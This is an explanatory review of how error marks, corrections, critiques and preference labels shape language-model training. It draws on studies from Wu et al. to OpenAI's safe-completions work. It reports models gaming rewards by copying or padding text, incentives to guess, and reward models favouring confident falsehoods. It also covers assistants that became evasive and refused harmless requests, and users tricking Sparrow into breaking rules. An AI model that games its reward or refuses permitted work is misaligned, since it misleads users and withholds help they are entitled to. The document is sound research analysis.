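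P_now is the probability that the policy gives the token, and P_start is the probability that the starting model gives it. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its size. Most tokens don't end a segment, so they receive only the penalty.

An unmarked segment earns +1 instead of 0, which makes a large difference. With the weights of 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for relevance, a sentence with no commas or semicolons earns:

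| Sentence | Facts | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and relevant | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| True but irrelevant | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| False but relevant | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

If the reward models make no mistakes and each claim in the answers about Canada is a separate, relevant sentence, A gets 3.8, B gets 1.6 and an empty answer gets 0 before the completeness score and the penalty are applied. A simple count of faults would instead rank A last.

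If anything, the rule rewards guesses too much. A relevant sentence with probability p of being true has an expected reward of p − 0.2, so including any claim more than 20% likely to be right raises the expected reward. If the model assigned a 40% probability to Meighen having governed until 1926, stating the date would raise the expected reward by 0.2. Labels that record only errors can therefore reward guessing, depending on how the developer converts them into numbers.

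The completeness reward model was trained on comparisons built from raters' corrections. After marking an answer, raters corrected it and added what was missing. The researchers matched each part of the corrected answer to a sentence in the passages and did the same for four new answers from the starting model. They then paired the new answers according to how well their passage sentences matched those of the corrected answer, which produced 6,821 training pairs.

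Raters judged 75% of the original answers incomplete. Of the missing sentences they pointed to, 31% contained an answer to the question rather than background.

### What the trained models did

The raters then marked errors in 200 test answers from each trained model. They found fewer factual errors, and less irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, after training on marks than after training on choices. Compared with the starting model, training on choices also greatly reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text more common.

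The reward models' scores on the full test set follow the same pattern:

| Model | Sentences flagged for facts | Sub-sentences flagged for relevance, repetition or coherence | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.1% | 48.7% | −0.053 |
| Trained on choices | 21.9% | 51.8% | 0.101 |
| Trained on marks | 18.4% | 48.7% | 0.139 |

By this measure, training on choices produced about half the factual improvement that training on marks did. The measure is biased towards the model trained on marks, because the reward models that graded it were also used to train it. The raters' judgements are better evidence, although the raters also used the categories of the marking task.

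On completeness, raters preferred the mark-trained model's answer in 19.5% of comparisons with the choice-trained model and the other answer in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. When asked which answer was better overall, they preferred the mark-trained model's in 30.5% of comparisons (61) and the other in 24.5% (49). Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the evidence that the mark-trained model makes fewer errors is stronger than the evidence that people liked its answers more.

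Training on either kind of label corrected the starting model's mistake about Meighen. Both trained models gave the dates as July 1920 to December 1921 and June to September 1926. The choice-trained model also added a sentence about when Meighen led the Conservative party. This is only one example, and the models could copy from the passages, but it shows that training on preference labels can remove a factual error when raters can check it.

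### Relevance against completeness

Fewer errors could simply mean that the model wrote less. In this case it didn't, because the average answer in the development set (questions set aside for tuning) grew from 96.7 tokens before training on marks to 101.8 afterwards. Wu and colleagues also removed each reward in turn:

| Rewards used in training | Sub-sentences passing the relevance check | Sentences passing the fact check | Completeness score | Average length |
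|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 96.7 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179.3 |
| Without facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 93.9 |

The last row is the closest test of whether error marks make a model evasive. Without the completeness reward, the model's answers were about 8% shorter than with all three rewards, and they left out relevant information. But they were only about 3% shorter than the starting model's answers and scored slightly higher on completeness. The tendency to say less was therefore weak, which is to be expected when every unmarked sentence earns a point and a penalty keeps the model close to the starting model. A reward of 0 for sound sentences and −1 for faulty ones might have produced answers with much less information.

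Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages. A copied sentence is almost certain to be true, so it earns the factual reward whether or not the user needs it. Removing the factual reward instead led the model to answer briefly and directly but make up much more.

The project page by Wu and colleagues describes the relevance and completeness rewards as competitors. The relevance reward favours short answers, the completeness reward favours long ones, and the two reach a balance during training. The researchers could move this balance by changing the relevance weight alone:

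| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences passing the relevance check | Sentences passing the fact check | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Punishing irrelevance more heavily made answers shorter and raised the share of false sentences in them. The usual worry about error marks is the opposite, that a model will become more accurate by saying less.

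The way the researchers counted errors may partly explain this. More than 80% of the factual errors that raters marked were in direct answers to the question, not in background information. Suppose an answer has two direct sentences, each with a 30% chance of being false. Adding two copied sentences, each with a 2% chance, cuts the share of false sentences from 30% to 16%, even though the answer contains slightly more errors on average. A developer who tracks errors per sentence would see this padding as an improvement in truthfulness.

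Padding can't explain much of the main result, because the average length hardly changed when all three rewards were in use. But it makes the differences between the three weights hard to interpret. A better measure would count errors in the direct answers separately.

### Knowing where the error is

The gain may come from marks showing the policy which part of an answer to change. Wu and colleagues tested this separately, without raters, in an experiment on toxic language. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, using Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. One version got a single reward for the whole text, equal to 1 minus its toxicity. The other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused.

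Suppose a text has a toxicity of 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The first version gets a single reward of 0.4 at the end, which is 1 minus the final toxicity. The second gets a reward after each sentence, −0.1, −0.5 and 0, for a total of −0.6. The two totals always differ by 1, so both versions rank whole texts identically, but only the second version learns that the second sentence was the problem.

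Without this training, the average toxicity of the worst of four samples was 0.192. Training with a single reward for the whole text lowered it to 0.130, and training with a reward for each sentence lowered it to 0.081. Sentence rewards also kept the writing more fluent. The researchers tuned the settings for each version separately, which may explain some of the difference, but both versions used the same toxicity detector. Locating the fault therefore seems to help even when the question asked about the text stays the same.

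The experiment with raters had another difference, which is that the reward model trained on choices was poor. It picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%. The completeness model was right in 70.9% of its pairs, and the factual model judged 77.8% of sentences correctly. (The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 68% of the sentences in its training data had no error.)

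The researchers suggest that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault. The amount of data may also have mattered. They had about 15,000 usable choices, but these covered fewer than 3,000 questions. With a dataset as large as HelpSteer3-Preference, a preference reward model might learn much more. The experiment is therefore better evidence for marking errors on a small budget than for marking errors in general.

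### Asking about one rule at a time

A developer can also ask raters about faults without having them mark any text. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow on two kinds of label. Raters chose the best of several replies, as in ordinary preference training. They also tried to trick the chatbot into breaking a particular rule and then said whether it had.

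The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of label. The second model took a rule and the conversation as input and predicted whether the chatbot had broken the rule. They then used both models to train the policy. Raters agreed more often when the rule was specific, which fits the high agreement on individual error types that Wu and colleagues found.

DeepMind (2022) reported that participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking a rule 8% of the time, and could trick the original model roughly three times as often. Participants judged Sparrow's answers to their factual questions plausible and supported by its evidence 78% of the time. Sparrow could show evidence from the web with its replies, so the gains don't come from the rule labels alone. A plausible answer that agrees with its source can still be false if the source is wrong.

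Glaese and colleagues found that the version trained by reinforcement learning abstained less often, so it did not become more evasive in the most obvious way. Two parts of the design may have helped. The preference labels rewarded useful content, which a rule against harmful advice can't do. Raters also judged each rule separately, so the reward model could learn which behaviour was at fault instead of treating the whole reply as bad. Because the reward also directly favoured concise replies, a change in their length would be weak evidence of the rule labels' effect.

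For the answers about Canada, a rule such as "do not state a date that the source contradicts" would penalize A but not B. Only the preference labels could then penalize B for withholding the names. It therefore makes sense to collect both kinds of label from the start, although the preference labels would not help if raters chose B because it is safe.

### Judging steps up to the first mistake

Wu and colleagues compare their sentence rewards to the "step-by-step process reward" that OpenAI researchers tested on mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people read solutions written by a language model and label each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect step. The labellers gave about 800,000 step labels to 75,000 solutions.

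Stopping at the first error loses less in a calculation than in an answer about history. The steps after a mistake in a calculation usually depend on it, so it is hard to say whether they are correct. In answer A, whether the constituency is right doesn't depend on the dates, and a rater who stopped at the first error would leave the rest unchecked.

The researchers trained one reward model on the step labels and another on whether the final answer was right, which a computer can check. Training on final answers is called outcome supervision. For each of 500 test problems, each reward model selected the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. The model trained on steps selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the model trained on outcomes did so for 72.4%. Taking the most common final answer would have solved 69.6%.

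The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were the same. The large step-trained model provided the labels in place of humans. Step labels still worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data they tested, including when that model provided both kinds of label.

This is good evidence that the location of an error is useful. The two labels contain the same information when a solution is correct. When it is wrong, the outcome label shows only that there is a mistake, while the step label also shows where the first one is. If a solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely at each, the location adds about 3.3 bits. Neither label came from a preference question, so the result doesn't show that asking raters to find errors works better than asking which answer they prefer.

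It also can't show whether the policy became evasive, because the researchers used the reward models to select solutions and didn't train the policy on them. Their scoring rule could still favour short solutions, because it multiplied the estimated chances that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps, each 98% likely to be correct, scores 82%, while one with twenty such steps scores 67%. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a solution that leaves out a necessary step usually fails to reach the answer, than in a subject like Canadian history, where an answer can leave out a name and still read well.

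### Correcting the passage

A correction contains more information than a mark, because it also shows what the text should have been. In *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues tested corrections on models that describe images, which often mention objects that aren't in the picture. Raters corrected the false passages and left the rest alone. The original and corrected descriptions then formed a pair, with the corrected one as the preferred answer.

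The researchers trained the model on these pairs with a version of direct preference optimisation that gave extra weight to the words raters had changed. Almost every difference within a pair is a correction, so the training signal concentrates on the false claims.

With about 1,400 corrected descriptions, the method reduced the model's rate of false content by 34.8%. It also did better than LLaVA-RLHF, which had used 10,000 preference labels. This suggests that one correction is as useful for training as several preference labels, but the two systems had different starting models and training data, so the comparison can't reliably show how many.

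Corrections also help prevent empty answers if raters replace false content instead of deleting it. If a rater changes "a red umbrella" to "a blue umbrella", the preferred description is as informative as the original. If the rater deletes the umbrella, training on the pair encourages the model to mention less. A lower rate of false content wouldn't distinguish between these cases, so a developer should also count the true details that remain. For answer A, the best correction would give Meighen's two terms with their dates, while the easiest would just cut the last sentence.

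### Marking what people like and dislike

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, and a language model, rather than the raters, rewrote the disliked passages. The paper is the most direct recent comparison between detailed feedback and ordinary preference labels.

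The researchers collected reviews of restaurants and other businesses, news articles, Wikipedia articles and AI research papers. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding requests about them, such as designing staff training based on a customer's review, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote two answers to each request. In a pilot study, three people marked passages and explained their reasons in their own words. The researchers grouped these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new raters then marked passages in both answers to each request, ticked the reasons that applied and chose the better answer.

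Marking added little time. Marking and choosing took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for choosing alone. CH-Wang and colleagues think this is because raters already had to read two long answers and work out what they thought of them.

Raters marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones. They could mark either, so the imbalance suggests that people find it more natural to point out faults than merits, at least in answers from a fairly weak model. The marks were also long, averaging roughly 79 words (about 115,000 words in 1,448 passages), so many were complaints about a whole paragraph.

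Raters' agreement on the choices was moderate (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement on exact passages and reasons was close to zero. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the raters were mostly marking different things rather than disagreeing, because nobody asked them to mark everything, and one rater might well endorse another's marks if shown them. That is plausible for complaints about style, but low agreement about facts would be more worrying, because a false date is false whether or not a second rater marks it. Wu and colleagues got much higher agreement by asking about whole sentences and specific errors, with a source to check against.

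#### From marks to pairs

The Llama model then received its own answer, the rater's marks and reasons, and the source document. It revised one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and produced a complete new version at each step. An answer with three disliked passages therefore had four versions, including the original. Each new version formed a training pair with the one before it and counted as the better of the two. In total, 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs.

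The researchers trained the same Llama model on different sets of pairs. Four people compared the resulting models on 40 new requests, and an AI judge compared them on 138. The researchers converted these judgments into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and uses the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry rule. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
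|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to copy | 1377 | 1353 |
| Choices between two original answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single edits, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Single edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all the single edits scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ordinary choices when humans judged the answers, which means people would prefer its answer about 73% of the time. The margin is uncertain because there were only 263 human comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate between 51% and 81%. With the AI judge, the gap was 253 points.

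#### What the gain came from

Raters marked errors in both answers before choosing the better one, and they were instructed to consider those marks. Both sets of training data therefore came from the same careful reading, so the gain can't come from raters noticing more faults when marking errors than when choosing an answer.

The number of pairs doesn't explain much either. Cutting the single edits from 1,303 pairs to 277 lowered the model's score with human judges by 14 points, well within the noise. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol is more than nine times faster per pair than ordinary choices, but they warn against just counting pairs, and this result supports the warning.

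Which edits the model learns from may matter more. Training on the first edit of every answer gave a rating of 1525, while training on the same number of edits from anywhere in the answers gave 1620. The difference was even larger with the AI judge. The first disliked passage is usually near the beginning of an answer, so a model trained only on first edits has less chance to learn what goes wrong later.

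The rewriting is therefore the most likely source of the gain. Two independent answers usually each have some advantages, so the model learns some bad habits from the winner along with the good ones. A rewrite keeps most of the original and changes what a person disliked, which makes it clearer what the model should learn. The contrast with the original seems to be essential, since a model that only copied the final rewrites did no better than one with no training.

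But the experiment has no condition in which the model rewrote its answers without marks. The model might have improved its answers anyway, and the raters' marks might have added only a little. Comparing these rewrites with ones made without marks and ones made with randomly placed marks would show how much the human feedback contributed. CH-Wang and colleagues mention using marks from a language model as a possible next step, but they had not tried this.

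The training methods also differed slightly. The models trained on rewritten pairs all started from the model trained to copy the final rewrites, while the model trained on choices started from the original model. Copying hadn't raised the rating, so the starting point probably made little difference. The researchers chose the best training formula for each set of pairs, and one standard formula failed badly on the single edits. A developer who swapped rewritten pairs into an existing system without changing the formula could therefore get a worse model.

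#### Better liked, not necessarily truer

CH-Wang and colleagues measured which answers people preferred. One of the 19 reasons for disliking a passage was that it stated something false, but others were that it was too wordy, had the wrong tone or said something the rater disagreed with. A model can gain Elo points by fixing any of these problems, so the rise from 1465 to 1634 isn't evidence that its answers became more truthful.

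The rewriting model could also replace one falsehood with another. It had access to the source document, but it was the same small model that had made the original mistake. The researchers did not assume that every edit was an improvement, and they note that intermediate versions may be inconsistent in style or purpose.

The study doesn't report whether the trained model's answers became shorter or emptier. The rewriting instructions discouraged shortening, because the model had to keep each edit about as long as the original text unless the feedback called for a change. A published example suggests that padding may be the greater risk. The original answer included a short sentence inferring that a restaurant reviewer wanted generous toppings on nachos. The rewrite replaced it with two long sentences about why toppings matter, which add no facts from the review but might still satisfy a rater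 who had complained of a lack of depth.

### Keeping the written criticism

Later work has continued to use more of what raters write. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, orders the methods by how much of a critique they use. At one end, the model trains on the critique's full text. At the other, the developer reduces the judgement to a single number, as in ordinary preference training. Methods that reward individual steps fall in between.

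For answer A, the full training example would contain the question, a critique saying that Meighen left office in December 1921, and the corrected answer. Early methods trained the model on the corrected answer alone. According to the survey, later ones included the critique in the input, so that the model could learn how a particular criticism leads to a particular change.

The two versions teach slightly different skills. A model that is given the critique during training learns to use criticism, which helps when a user or another model provides it. But a user who just asks who governed Canada in 1920 gives the model no criticism to use. A developer who keeps the critiques would therefore have to test the model's first answers separately from its revisions, and count both the false claims it makes and the true ones it leaves out.

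## Models trained on raters' choice of the more harmful answer

A developer can learn about faults without asking raters to mark or correct them, by having raters pick the worse of two answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this for part of the dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where raters picked the more harmful of two replies from a chatbot built by Anthropic. For the other part, raters answered the more usual question of which reply was more helpful.

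### Picking the worse reply

The raters were crowdworkers who chatted with the model and saw two replies at every turn. The conversation continued from the reply they picked. On the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based job, with instructions to reward honesty as well as helpfulness. On the harmfulness task, they tried to get the model to say something offensive or help with something like a bank robbery.

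Raters could also show how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally. The first round of data contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmfulness comparisons.

A reward model must score the better reply higher, so when a rater picks the more harmful reply, the other one is treated as better. A copy of the data on Hugging Face labels the more harmful reply "rejected" and the other "chosen". This assumes that the rater, if asked for the less harmful reply, would have picked the one labeled "chosen". Research on choosing and rejecting gives some reason to doubt that.

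Reversing a label can't add information the rater didn't give. If both replies are harmful, the reversed label still favours a harmful reply. If neither is harmful, the rater has little reason to pick either and may well click the weakest preference, which removes the comparison from the dataset. The dataset therefore probably had few clear comparisons between a curt refusal and one that gives reasons.

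A reward model will still score one refusal above another even if raters never compared the two. Suppose raters pick a harmful reply as the worse one 95% of the time when the alternative is a curt refusal, but only 90% of the time when it is an explained refusal, which gives them more text to object to. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the curt refusal then gets about 0.75 more reward than the explained one.

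### Why the assistants became evasive

Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything even slightly sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The models' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the raters' data, while their helpfulness scores could still rise.

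The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that a reply like "I can't answer that" scores very well on a harmful request and is much easier to learn than being helpful. This is the argument that fault labels reward silence, applied to harm instead of factual error. The second is that each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the model rarely saw a good way to handle a harmful request, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the user out of it. They call a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator".

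As a partial remedy, they trained the models on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also recommended that future raters pick the best reply instead of the most harmful one. But in early trials, raters who were trying to provoke harm sometimes got confused and made mistakes when they had to pick the least harmful reply. Asking for the more harmful reply matched what these raters were trying to do.

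In *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) put more of the blame on what raters rewarded. They write that the assistant became evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. They suspect this happened because the instructions asked only about harm, and add in a footnote that asking for the more harmful reply may have contributed.

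The first of these explanations seems stronger. A curt refusal is almost never the more harmful of two replies, so it would do well whether raters picked the more harmful reply or the less harmful one. Asking for the worse reply could still matter by changing the conversation, since raters who picked the better reply would have steered the model towards better examples. But the dataset has no picks of either the less harmful or the less helpful reply, so it can't be used to separate the effect of asking for the worse reply from the effect of asking about harm.

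#### Evasive about harm, confident about facts

Training on the same data could also lead a reward model to favour confident errors. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of replies that Anthropic researchers had ranked, and it picked the better reply 86% of the time. In the three cases where it was confidently wrong, the better reply admitted ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The reward model strongly preferred a reply that gave the number of electors as 270 (there are 538) over one that said "I don't know" and suggested a web search. The researchers wrote both replies by hand, so they may have differed too much from the training data to be a fair test.

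The helpfulness instructions told raters not to reward false statements and to check specific claims, but raters often preferred replies with broken web addresses that they could have caught by clicking. Training on the combined data still improved the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers think the instructions about honesty explain the improvement. Because the test was multiple choice, it couldn't show whether a model would have volunteered the true answer or avoided the question.

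A developer could therefore get a model that refuses too many requests that look harmful and too often makes up answers to the rest. A refusal rate averaged over all requests would hide both problems.

### What Constitutional AI changed

The researchers behind *Constitutional AI* replaced the human harmfulness labels with labels from a language model. They kept the human labels for helpfulness.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful replied to prompts meant to provoke harm. About a quarter of these prompts were written by people and the rest by a language model. The researchers then asked the model to find specific ways in which its reply was harmful and to rewrite it. They did this four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 written principles picked at random. They then trained a new model on the rewritten replies, which were rarely evasive.

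In the second stage, the new model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model picked between them. One of the principles for this choice begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and continues with an instruction to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. This covers more than harm, because such a person wouldn't just end the conversation. The researchers combined 182,831 of these choices with 135,296 human choices about helpfulness, then trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way.

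The researchers report that the resulting assistant was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. At a given level of helpfulness, raters also judged it less harmful than the assistants trained on human harmfulness labels. But the researchers had changed the instructions for this evaluation, telling raters to prefer the more thoughtful and open reply when two were equally harmless. Under the new instructions, the assistants trained on human labels scored worse on harmlessness late in their training, which the researchers attribute to growing evasiveness. Raters following the old instructions might have favored the same evasive replies.

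Too much training with the new method made the assistant overly harsh, or made it add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help.

It is hard to say which change removed the evasiveness. The second stage used a different judge, asked for the less harmful reply instead of the more harmful one, and described a good reply more broadly. It also started from a model that already engaged with sensitive requests. The written criticism in the first stage probably mattered least, because large models produced almost equally harmless rewrites without it, and their criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated.

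### Does avoiding harm make a reward model harder to fool?

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained one set of reward models on the helpfulness part of the dataset, another on the harmfulness part and a third on both. They trained each of six small language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, three times on each set of data, which produced 54 reward models.

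Tanwar and Atanasova then tested whether the reward models gave the best answer the highest score. On a test of factual accuracy, the harmlessness models picked the right answer 32.5% of the time and the helpfulness models 27.7%. The harmlessness models did much better on tests designed to mislead reward models, in which the worse answer looks good but may, for instance, respond to a slightly different request. They conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers.

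A less flattering explanation is that a reward model trained on the harmfulness data could simply learn to score polished, cooperative answers low, because the worse reply in that data was often the one that cooperated with the user. It would then do well when the polished answer is misleading and badly when the polished answer is better.

The table compares these explanations on tests with two answers, where guessing would score 50%. The second column of figures shows what the helpfulness models would have scored with all their choices reversed.

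| Test | Helpfulness models | Helpfulness models, reversed | Harmlessness models | Models trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 87.4% | 12.6% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| AlpacaEval, hard pairs | 95.6% | 4.4% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 61.4% | 38.6% | 44.4% | 57.2% |
| LLMBar, traps written with GPT-4 | 22.8% | 77.2% | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| LLMBar, traps from similar requests | 23.5% | 76.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
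| XSTest, requests to answer | 91.4% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| XSTest, requests to refuse | 11.5% | 88.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |

The harmlessness models' scores are much closer to the reversed scores than to the originals. On the easy AlpacaEval pairs, which set answers from GPT-4 Turbo against those of a far weaker model, the harmlessness models preferred the weaker model's answer 82% of the time. An inability to tell the answers apart can't explain this, because it would give a rate of about 50%. These averages are much more consistent with a general bias against polished answers than with robustness, though they don't prove that the two kinds of reward model disagreed on each pair.

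LLMBar is especially useful as a check because it includes ordinary pairs as well as traps. A reward model that had become better at judging whether an answer follows the request should do well on both, but the harmlessness models scored below chance on the ordinary pairs. Across all 709 pairs in the AlpacaEval and LLMBar sets, the harmlessness models were right about 47% of the time and the helpfulness models about 56%. These totals depend on how many traps the test designers included, which is a good reason not to judge a reward model on traps alone.

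Some XSTest requests contain alarming words but are harmless, such as asking how to "kill" a frozen computer program. The harmlessness models scored the answer higher than the refusal in only 5.8% of these cases, so a policy trained on their scores would probably refuse nearly all such requests. The models trained on both parts scored the answer higher 63.9% of the time, and still scored refusal higher for 86.1% of the requests that should be refused. However, they were no better than the helpfulness models at avoiding the traps.

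Tanwar and Atanasova also switched off the 10% of neurons in the reward models that were most active on harmfulness data. The harmlessness models' scores rose from 17.8% to 35.4% on the easy AlpacaEval pairs and fell from 74.3% to 62.3% on the traps from similar requests. They take changes like these as a sign that neurons serving one aim suppress the other. But both scores moved towards 50%, which would also happen if switching off the neurons had merely made the models' choices more random.

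#### The small gain on factual accuracy

The factual test doesn't fit the reversal as neatly, because it has more than two answers. If there were four, guessing would score 25%, so neither kind of reward model was very good at recognising true answers. The harmlessness models did better than the helpfulness models in five of the six language models. In the largest, the helpfulness model scored higher (35.7% against 33.8%), and the model trained on both parts scored highest, at 37.5%. The harmlessness models' advantage may therefore disappear in larger models. The advantage could also come from giving polished answers lower scores, if the false answers in the test tended to be more confident or detailed.

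Even a large gain would be weak evidence about asking raters to find errors, because harm is different from falsehood. Accurate instructions for making a weapon are harmful, while a wrong date for the end of Arthur Meighen's term usually isn't. At one point Bai and colleagues suggested that raters treat confident inaccuracy as harmful, but they sent this to a small group of regular raters, while a larger group worked mainly on provoking harm.

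The two parts of the dataset also came from different conversations. The helpfulness part consists largely of ordinary requests and the other part of attempts to provoke harm, so a reward model could learn to treat the topic as a warning sign. The helpfulness part was also almost three times as large by the original counts. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't train any policies, so their results can't show how training on these rewards would have changed a model's answers.

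### Making needless refusals costly

A developer who wants to discourage needless refusals has to decide which ones are needless, and raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreements concerned matters such as length, format or an ambiguous request, but some were about refusals. One prompt was a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer was that there were none, and the other listed some.

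Raters also disagreed about how a model should refuse. In a sample of disagreements from the first dataset, about a fifth involved two answers that both refused the request. Asking which answer is more harmful doesn't help raters choose between two refusals, and if they are asked which is better, they have to apply their own standards.

Reward models tend not to reflect this disagreement. Developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training data included every rater's choice. If three of four raters prefer a refusal, a policy could learn to refuse as if all four had preferred it. An explicit rule about when to refuse, like the new evaluation instructions in *Constitutional AI*, at least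 makes the developer responsible for the decision.

OpenAI has since built such a rule into the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that judges the safety of the model's answer instead of deciding from the request alone whether to refuse. The model first learns to reason about OpenAI's written policies. The reward then penalises unsafe content according to its severity and gives credit for help, including indirect help such as pointing the user to a safer alternative.

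A made-up example shows why this discourages empty refusals. Suppose each answer gets a help score from 0 to 1 and a harm score from 0 to 4, and the reward is the help score minus the harm score.

| Reply to a risky request | Help | Harm | Reward for avoiding harm only | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation and a safer alternative | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
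| Full instructions | 1 | 3 | −3 | −2 |

A model trained only to avoid harm earns no more reward for offering a safer alternative than for refusing. If training also rewards helpfulness, the alternative scores higher than a curt refusal, and giving the full instructions still scores lowest.

OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 and compared it with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, that its remaining failures were less severe, and that it was substantially more helpful. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. Controlled experiments provide better evidence, and in those both people and automatic graders favoured the new method over refusal training.

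*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to explain themselves and suggest safer alternatives. Its own method still has the model refuse, but more constructively.

All these remedies reward a model for saying more when it can do so safely, which doesn't make what it says true.
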